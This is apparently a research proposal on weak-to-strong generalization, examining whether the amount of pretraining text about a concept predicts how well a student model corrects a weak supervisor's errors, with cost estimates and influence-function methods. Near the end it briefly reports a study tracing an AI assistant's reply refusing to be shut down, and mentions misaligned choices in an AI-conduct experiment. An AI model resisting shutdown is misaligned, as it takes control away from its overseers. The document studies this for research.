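The weak labels would be 75% accurate for every concept and identical for all five models, since otherwise more text could also improve the supervisor. The researchers could produce random errors by flipping a quarter of the correct labels, or systematic errors by applying only half of the rule and labeling a sale dravish whenever the seller delivers first. If half of the sales are dravish, and in another quarter the seller delivers first to someone he knows, the systematic labels are wrong on exactly that quarter.

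The dose should matter more when the supervisor's errors are systematic than when they are random. With systematic errors, the supervisor's shortcut fits all the labels and the true rule fits only 75% of them, so the student will learn the true rule only if pretraining has given it a strong advantage. With random errors, no other simple rule fits the labels better than the true one, so the student might learn it at any dose.

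The shortcut might be so easy to copy that recovery is zero at every dose, and we would then learn nothing about prevalence from the experiment. A small pilot should check for this. If recovery is zero throughout, the supervisor could label some of the tempting sales correctly, and the data could include more of these sales to keep the labels 75% accurate.

For each concept in each model, the researchers would finetune one student on the labels with random errors, another on the labels with systematic errors, and a ceiling model on correct labels. They would use 4,000 items and five random seeds. They would also probe each pretrained model before finetuning it. They would then have measurements of dose, salience and recovery for the same concepts.

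Concepts with similar rules could interfere with one another. Wei and colleagues checked for interference by training three more models, each with only one category of inserted text, and found that these models behaved like the one trained with all the categories. Fifty made-up rules about sales, loans and promises have more in common than biographies and book passages do, so the proposed study would need its own check, such as an extra model trained with just ten of the concepts.

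### What it would cost

Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, that is

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

A modern GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours, to train one model. Real runs are less efficient. Li and colleagues trained models of this size on similar amounts of text in at most 12 hours on 16 GPUs, or up to 192 GPU-hours. The five models would therefore take roughly 400 to 1,000 GPU-hours. A single run in the study by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

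Finetuning adds little computation. Each run makes two passes over 4,000 items of 200 tokens, which takes about 24 seconds of computation. The 3,750 runs (50 concepts, five models, three kinds of label and five seeds) take 25 GPU-hours in total, plus the time to load and test the models.

The rotation also makes the study quite sensitive. Suppose a student's accuracy, averaged over seeds, typically differs by 4 points from the value predicted from its concept, model and dose. Across the four doses above zero, the standard error of the slope is then 1.8 points per tenfold increase in dose for one concept and 0.25 for all 50 together. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.7 points per tenfold increase, or about 2 points between 10 documents and 10,000. If the true slope also varies across concepts, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the detectable gain rises to about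 1.1 points per tenfold increase.

### What the dose-response curve could look like

Plotting recovery against the number of documents could give several shapes. The values below are invented PGRs.

| Documents about the concept | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the log count | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Threshold | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
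| Plateau | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No effect | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A straight line would best support the simplest form of the prevalence hypothesis. Corpus counts would then help predict recovery on any concept within the range tested. Each further equal gain in recovery would also require ten times as much text as the last.

If there is a threshold, counts would be useful only for separating concepts below it from those above it. Doses a factor of ten apart would locate the threshold only roughly, but a second round could narrow it down by testing 200, 400 and 700 documents.

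Averaging across concepts can hide thresholds in individual concepts. If a quarter of the concepts jumped between 0 and 10 documents, another quarter between 10 and 100, and so on, the average would climb in equal steps, as if every concept followed a straight line. The researchers should also look at each concept's own curve, which they can do because each concept gets all five doses.

A plateau would mean that a little text helps a lot and more text adds almost nothing. This might be the most convenient result for a developer, because a few hundred documents about a neglected concept would be enough.

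Recovery could also fall at the highest doses. Toxicity under steering was lowest with 10% 4chan data and rose beyond that. If recovery followed a similar curve, a straight-line fit could miss the effect. However, the two experiments differ greatly in scale, since 10,000 documents are only 0.025% of the proposed corpus.

If recovery really is flat, the other measurements can help explain why. If probes on the pretrained models are no better at 10,000 documents than at zero, the models didn't learn the concept from the documents, so the experiment didn't test the hypothesis. If students at zero documents already come close to the ceiling, the weak labels were enough for them to learn the rule, and the task was too easy. If salience rises with the number of documents but recovery doesn't, despite plenty of room to improve, the hypothesis fails at the link from salience to recovery.

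PGR can stay flat even when the added text helps the student. Suppose the student scores 78% and the ceiling is 81% with no added documents, and these rise to 86% and 97% with 10,000 documents. If the weak labels are 75% accurate in both cases, PGR is 0.5 in both, although the student has gained 8 percentage points. The extra text taught the model more about the concept, but the student still recovered only half of the gap between the weak labels' accuracy and the ceiling.

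### Count, share and variety

Recovery may depend on the number of documents about a concept or on their share of the corpus. To find out which, researchers could train more models on 100 billion tokens, with some concepts at 1,000 documents and others at 5,000. If the number matters, 1,000 documents should produce as much recovery in the large corpus as in the small one. If the share matters, matching that recovery in the large corpus should take 5,000. Each of these models would need about 420 GPU-hours.

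A text's share of the training corpus affects how well a model memorises it. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts the same number of times into two corpora of different sizes, and the models trained on the larger corpus generally remembered them less well.

Forgetting is a likely reason, because in a larger corpus more unrelated text separates one copy from the next. In another experiment, the team inserted all the copies in the first quarter of training, and the finished model did not remember them. When the copies came in the last quarter, the model remembered more than when they were spread evenly.

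The threshold that Merullo and colleagues found for facts did not depend on timing, perhaps because pairs such as Paris and France recur so often that a model has little chance to forget the connection. A concept such as harmfulness is probably more like a fact in this respect than like a passage from one book. If so, the number of documents would be the better measure, but no experiment has tested whether it predicts recovery.

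The five doses also mix amount with variety, because ten documents cannot cover as many different sales as 10,000 can. Three further conditions would separate the two:

- 10 different documents, once each
- the same 10 documents, 100 times each
- 1,000 different documents, once each

Comparing a model trained once on ten documents with one trained on them 100 times measures the effect of repetition. Replacing those 1,000 copies with 1,000 different documents then measures the effect of variety.

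Existing results suggest that variety helps, though not reliably. *Hubble* includes models trained on rewordings of the biographies and of some questions from the MMLU knowledge test. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied details better after training on many rewordings than after training on exact copies. But the models could not answer MMLU questions that appeared in their training data only in reworded form. In *LECAT*'s small controlled runs, a mixture also worked slightly better than repetition.

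### From invented concepts to honesty

A made-up rule about sales is much simpler than honesty. The model already represents strangers and payments, so it only has to learn which of these familiar features go together. To recognise dishonesty, it has to infer what a speaker believes and compare that with what they say. A billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens may not learn to do this at any prevalence.

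The researchers could make the invented concepts gradually harder, with some depending on one feature, some on two or three, and a few on whether a character believes what he says. If the harder concepts need more documents, then the number that is enough for simple rules is too low for honesty. If the harder concepts show no recovery at all, the model is probably too small for drawing conclusions about honesty.

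Text about natural traits also contains mistakes. People often call a harmless chemical dangerous because its name sounds artificial, and a model learns from those judgements as well as from the correct ones. Every document in the basic design applies the rule correctly, but in an additional version, a fifth of the documents could judge sales by the supervisor's shortcut. More text would then make both the shortcut and the truth more salient, and recovery might no longer rise with the dose. This version would test the worry that future models will easily imitate human errors.

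The number of documents that a small model needs is a poor estimate for a large one, because in *Hubble* the larger models remembered texts after fewer copies than the smaller ones did. The shape of the curve is more likely to carry over, and repeating the experiment at two or three model sizes would test this.

Researchers could instead study a natural concept by removing the text about it from a corpus and adding back a set amount. Removing only the intended text is hard. Tice and colleagues' filter for discussion of AI flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. A filter for everything that judges an action by the harm it could do might remove even more, including much of law, medicine and fiction. The model could then do badly on harmlessness because it knows less about people in general. Adding back random portions of the removed text would give a usable series of doses, but the doses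 would vary all of that text, not just the text about the concept.

In the experiment on AI conduct, misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on questions without matching documents, which suggests that synthetic documents can affect a natural trait beyond the cases they describe. The documents might help recovery less, because a model can learn to choose the well-behaved option without getting better at telling when a weak supervisor is wrong.

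### Adding the text to an existing model

Continuing to train a finished model on text that contains the concepts takes much less compute. Tice and colleagues tried this with 1 billion extra tokens, half from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI and half repeated from earlier training. After finetuning and DPO, 15.2% of the resulting model's choices were misaligned, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout pretraining, which saw about ten times as many in all.

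Training on a billion extra tokens would take about 4 GPU-hours for a model with 1 billion parameters and 29 for one with 7 billion, so the whole rotation with five 7-billion-parameter models would take about 150 GPU-hours. Pretraining just one 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, at the main design's 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 4,100. The saving matters because the larger models could handle more realistic concepts.

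The drawback of continued training is that all the added text comes at the end. Late text had the largest effect on the base models in the AI-conduct experiment, and *Hubble* shows that models retain late text better and can lose early text entirely. A hundred documents at the end may have as much effect as several hundred spread across pretraining. Continued training could therefore show that text about a concept improves recovery, but it would probably exaggerate how much each document in an ordinary corpus contributes.

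The researchers could measure the exaggeration by training the model on a further billion tokens of ordinary text after the documents, then testing recovery again. They could also test a few concepts with a 1-billion-parameter model, both by training it from scratch with the documents included and by adding the documents to an already trained model. If both methods give a curve of the same shape, the second, which takes less compute, would be good enough for comparing concepts, though not for estimating how many documents each one needs.

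The same approach would turn the reward-modelling experiment of Burns and colleagues into a proper test on a natural trait. Researchers could take a public set of preferences about harmlessness and train students on 0, 1, 10 or 100% of its conversations before training them on the weak labels. Unrelated conversations would make up the rest, so that every student trains on the same amount of chat. If all the replies came from weaker models, the students could not learn better answers from them. Public preference data and a few small models would be enough for the experiment.

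## Tracing recovered answers back to training documents

An experiment that adds pretraining text can show whether recovery rises with the amount added, but not which documents led to a particular answer. Suppose a weak supervisor labels "You'd have to be dead not to laugh" as a negative review because it contains "dead", and the student calls it positive anyway. The student's corpus contained film reviews, often accompanied by plot summaries and cast lists. The reviews seem more likely to have helped because they judge films, but counting documents can't confirm that.

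Training-data attribution uses the model's weights to estimate how much each document contributed to an answer. Unlike OLMoTrace, which searches for matching wording, it can in principle find a relevant review that shares no phrase with the test item.

### The influence formula

Many of these methods build on influence functions, a technique from statistics that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how an answer would change if the training data contained one more copy of a document z:

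influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the list of all the model's weights, and f is a number that describes the answer, such as the log-probability of the correct label. The formula multiplies three things:

- The test gradient, ∇f(θ), gives the change in f for a small increase in each weight.
- The training gradient, ∇L(z, θ), does the same for L, the model's error in predicting the document's text. Training reduces this error, so it pushes the weights in the opposite direction, which explains the minus sign.
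- The inverse curvature, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the corpus. H, the Hessian matrix, measures how steeply the average training error rises when the weights move. Where it rises steeply, one document can hardly move them.

Suppose a model has two weights, a document pushes each up by 2, and f rises by 1 for each unit increase in either weight. If the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the document's influence on f is 2/10 + 2/1 = 2.2, and the second weight accounts for 2 of that.

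When f is a log-probability, a score of 1 means another copy of the document would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely. Grosse and colleagues rarely saw scores above 0.1, so each answer probably depended on many documents.

Log-probability is a poor choice of f for comparing items that a student got right with items it got wrong. In a two-label task, its gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student gives to the correct label. That factor is 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 0.8 when p is 0.2, so a document with the same underlying effect on both items would score 16 times higher on the one the student got wrong.

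The margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, doesn't have this problem. In one test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), a simple gradient method that used the loss on the whole response was no better than chance at finding the responsible training examples, with an average precision of about 0.10. Using the margin instead raised the average precision to 0.30.

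### Comparing corrected and uncorrected items

The following analysis is a proposal, and its example figures are invented. It would test whether documents about a concept support the student's correct answers on items where the weak label was wrong.

1. Train five students on the same weak labels with different random seeds. Among the test items that the supervisor got wrong, call an item corrected if all five students got it right and uncorrected if none did. A student that guesses between two labels would get an item right five times in a row only 3% of the time.
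2. Pair each corrected item with an uncorrected one of similar length, topic and supervisor confidence. Use only items that the ceiling model got right.
3. Draw three random samples of documents of similar length: some that judge cases by the concept, some that merely accompany it, and some on any subject. For sentiment, these could be film reviews, plot summaries and ordinary web pages.
4. Calculate the influence of every document on the margin of every item, then average the scores within each sample.
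5. Multiply each average by the number of such documents in the corpus to estimate their total influence.

The averages might look like this, in arbitrary units:

| | Reviews | Plot summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected items | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Uncorrected items | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Reviews support the correct answer both on items where the student corrected a wrong label and on items where it copied one, but their lead over plot summaries is 1.7 units larger on the corrected items. If the lead were the same on both, text about sentiment would not explain why the student corrected some wrong labels and copied others.

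The result of a comparison like this could easily change with the sample. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared influence scores between two labelled groups using different samples of 2,000 prompts. The difference between the groups ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so it even changed sign. Forty pairs of items might therefore be too few, and researchers should repeat the analysis on separate sets of pairs.

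### Approximations for large models

H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would have 10¹⁸ entries. Grosse and colleagues approximated H with EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature mainly from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these two matrices have 2 million entries in total, while the layer's full curvature matrix would have a trillion. They also left out the attention layers.

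The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is rarely true of a language model. A common remedy is to add a constant, called damping, to the curvature. The score then estimates what would happen if the finished model learned a little more from the document while keeping its weights and other outputs close to what they were. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that this differs from directly predicting the result of retraining without the document.

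Calculating a gradient for every document takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues sometimes scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the test item. This shortcut is unsuitable for a study of prevalence because it selects documents by vocabulary before measuring their influence. Their other approach was to score a large random sample for many test items at once.

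A random sample suits the proposed analysis, which needs average scores and doesn't need to find the single most influential document. But a few documents can have extremely high scores. For three of the queries that Grosse and colleagues examined, the distribution they fitted to the highest scores had an infinite standard deviation. The average could then depend heavily on whether the sample included one extreme document, so a study should also compare the groups by the ranks of their documents.

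### Influential documents and documents that state the answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages used to train an 8-billion-parameter model, rather than a sample. They compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, and the resulting index took up 87 terabytes. They compared their method, TrackStar, with BM25, a standard keyword search, on about 5,400 facts.

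BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.687, against 0.338 for TrackStar. (This measure is 1 if the highest-ranked passage that states the fact always comes first, and 0.5 if it always comes second.) The team then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, and BM25's by 0.83%.

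That second test favours TrackStar, because one training step changes the answer by roughly the product of the two gradients, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. Still, the result shows that a passage can move a model towards an answer without stating it. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

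In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found an even larger separation for reasoning. They scored the influence of 5 million documents for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions on each of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The table gives the share of questions whose answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents.

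| | 7-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often showed how to do a similar calculation, for example with code that finds the slope of a line. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others. This pattern did not hold for most factual questions, or for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning.

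Judging sentiment or harm is probably more like calculating a slope than recalling a capital city, because the same judgement applies to many new cases. If so, influence should be spread over many documents, and the same documents should influence many corrected items. Researchers could test this by correlating the documents' influence scores between pairs of corrected items, then checking whether the correlation is weaker when the two items come from different tasks in the same format.

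In these studies, nobody knew in advance which documents had taught the model an answer. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) came closer to knowing in *Under the Influence* by training small GPT-2 models with and without particular text. For facts, they removed sentences that mention both parts of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and some sentences that mention only one. They then tested attribution on facts that only the model trained on the full text had learned.

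Even there, at most 26% of the ten most influential Wikipedia sentences mentioned both parts. With K-FAC, a relative of EK-FAC, 19% mentioned both and 66% mentioned only one. For grammar, the results ranged from 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars" to 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself". Keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, but many of the other influential sentences were related, as "the boy hurt his knee" would be.

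The sentences that mention only one part of a fact are like the plot summaries in the sentiment example. If plot summaries score as highly as reviews, we can't tell from the influence scores alone whether the summaries helped or the method fails to distinguish them from reviews.

Document length can also distort the comparison. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They blame a correction that scales all gradients to the same magnitude, which gives more weight to a single mention in a short text. A short text such as "Two stars" could get an inflated score in the same way. Long documents have the opposite problem, because averaging dilutes the effect of one relevant sentence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that adding up only the highest-scoring tokens in each document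 identified 35 to 72 percentage points more of the true sources in a test with invented facts.

### From pretraining through the weak labels

The formula above assumes a single round of training. A weak-to-strong student has two, and the documents of interest all come from the first. Researchers could try to handle this in four ways:

| Approach | Document gradient | Test gradient | Main weakness |
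|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | Base model | Ignores the weak labels |
| Finetuned model | Student | Student | May be impossible with a new output layer |
| Mixed | Base model | Student | Ignores the curvature of finetuning |
| Multi-stage | Base model | Student | Assumes the student stays close to the base model |

The base model hasn't been trained on the weak labels, so its scores can't explain why the student disagreed with a particular label. They could still help test the link from prevalence to salience. *Concept Influence* (2026) traces influence on a direction in the model's activations, such as one found by a linear probe, instead of on the model's answer. With the probe's output as f, researchers could estimate which documents made sentiment easy to read from the base model.

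The finetuned model can be hard to score because many weak-to-strong students get a new output layer with one value for each label. Such a model no longer predicts words, so it has no error on the text of a pretraining document. Training the student to answer with ordinary words such as "positive" and "negative" avoids this problem, but the scores would then measure how the student would respond to the document after learning from the weak labels.

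Ruis and colleagues used the mixed approach, taking the document gradients and the curvature from the base model, and the test gradients from a version finetuned to follow instructions. This ignores any curvature from finetuning.

*Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) introduced a formula for both stages, and Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, adapted it to language models in which finetuning changes all the weights. Apart from a constant factor, it is

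influence = −∇f(θₛ)ᵀ (Hₛ + αI)⁻¹ H_b⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_b)

where b marks the base model and s the student. Reading from right to left, the document shifts the base model's weights, finetuning passes on part of the shift, and the shifted student gives a slightly different answer. The number α is the strength of an assumed pull that keeps the student near the base model. (I is the identity matrix, which applies this pull equally to every weight.)

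For a single weight with finetuning curvature h, a fraction α/(h + α) of the shift survives. With α = 1, a tenth survives if h is 9, and all of it if h is 0. The weak labels therefore erase most of pretraining's contribution to the weights they firmly determine and leave its contribution to the others intact, a difference the mixed approach does not account for.

Ordinary finetuning includes no such pull, so Bao and colleagues checked whether the weights stay close to their original values anyway. In two pairs of base and finetuned models, the weights had moved by no more than 8% of their original size. But those models were finetuned to follow instructions, and nobody has made the same check on students trained on weak labels. The formula also assumes that finetuning reached a minimum, whereas weak-to-strong training often stops early.

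In a test on a 560-million-parameter model, the multi-stage formula was better at finding sentences that state a fact than scoring only the finetuned model. The advantage nearly disappeared with large damping, and even the best results were far from perfect. The test is only indirect evidence that the formula measures influence, because Chang and colleagues showed that the sentences stating a fact are often not the ones that influence the model most.

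Other methods retrace the training steps and don't assume that training reached a minimum of the loss. Bao and colleagues consider one such method, SOURCE, well suited to training in several stages, but they could not compare it with their own method because its code was unavailable. Sindlinger and colleagues left such methods out because they are hard to scale to many test items.

### Checking the scores by retraining

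There are good reasons to doubt untested influence scores. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't always correspond to a change in its behaviour. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) reports that methods based on gradients, internal representations and shared wording agree little on how to rank the full training data.

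The most convincing check is to remove the highest-scoring documents, retrain the model and see whether it still gives the answers. When Ruis and colleagues did this with finetuning data, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of random documents.

The proposed study would need to repeat both stages. Researchers would choose the documents using half of the corrected items and keep the other half for testing. They would then pretrain new models, each without one of the following sets of documents, all of the same size:

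- the highest-scoring reviews
- random reviews
- random plot summaries
- random web pages

After pretraining, each model would learn from the original weak labels. If the influence scores are valid, removing the highest-scoring reviews should reduce the number of items the student corrects more than removing random reviews does. If text about the concept matters more than text that accompanies it, removing random reviews should reduce that number more than removing random plot summaries does. The second comparison is informative even if the influence scores are invalid.

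*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) provides a template, using models that work with tables of data. It compares removing the top-scored training tasks with removing four random subsets, while keeping the number of training updates the same. In one version, the top-scored and random tasks come from the same category, just as the first two conditions here both remove reviews.

Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, with three seeds for each of the four conditions and three for the unchanged model, would take roughly 1,200 to 2,900 GPU-hours in total. A check that needs less compute would be to score the models from the randomised experiment, where the researchers already know which documents taught each invented concept.

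The seeds are needed because scores vary between runs. *f-INE* (2025) found that three common methods gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed. One solution is to fix the starting weights and data order, as *MathaMAGICal* (2026) does in its retraining checks, but this tests whether a method predicts what happens in one particular run. A study of prevalence concerns what usually happens when a model trains on a given corpus. That is closer to the aim of *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), which tries to predict how the distribution of outcomes across runs depends on the data.

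### Total influence and the number of documents

Removing documents one at a time can also give a different estimate of their influence than removing them together. Suppose any 1,000 reviews are enough to teach a model sentiment and the corpus contains 50,000. Each review's individual influence would be near zero, and so would the sum of those influences, even though removing all 50,000 would destroy the ability. *GUDA* (2026), which studies image generators, therefore defines a group's influence by comparing the full model with one trained without the whole group.

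This problem would be worst for the most common concepts. Chang and colleagues found that the top results included fewer passages stating the fact when it occurred at least 10,000 times than when it was moderately common. One reason they suggest is that the model learned the most common facts early, so the final checkpoint had little left to learn about them. Low scores at the final checkpoint would therefore be very weak evidence against the prevalence hypothesis. Scoring several checkpoints would help, since *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that different kinds of text contribute most at different stages.

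A positive result that survived retraining would show that the student's corrections depend on text about the concept, but not that they depend on how much of that text there is. In the 22-billion-parameter model that Grosse and colleagues studied, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If one concept has a million documents with an average influence score of 1 and another has 20,000 with an average of 50, their total influence is the same, even though the first is 50 times more prevalent by document count.

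To separate the effect of the number of concept documents from that of their average influence, researchers could repeat the analysis on many tasks and use both to predict recovery. Under the prevalence hypothesis, the number should help predict recovery even among tasks with similar averages. If only the average predicts recovery, the kind of text matters more than its quantity.

A positive result also would not show that a developer should add more of the same documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. For example, a model that learned to recognise sarcasm from a review may learn little more from that review.

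Attribution might be most useful for deciding which kinds of text to count. Grosse and colleagues looked for the sources of a reply in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down. In their smallest model, the influential passages shared little with the reply except words such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel about HAL, a ship's computer whose crew is preparing to leave. A list of phrases about AI conduct would probably miss that scene. Researchers could use attribution on half of their tasks to find such unexpected kinds of text and add them to the measure of prevalence. They could then test whether the new counts predict recovery on the other half.
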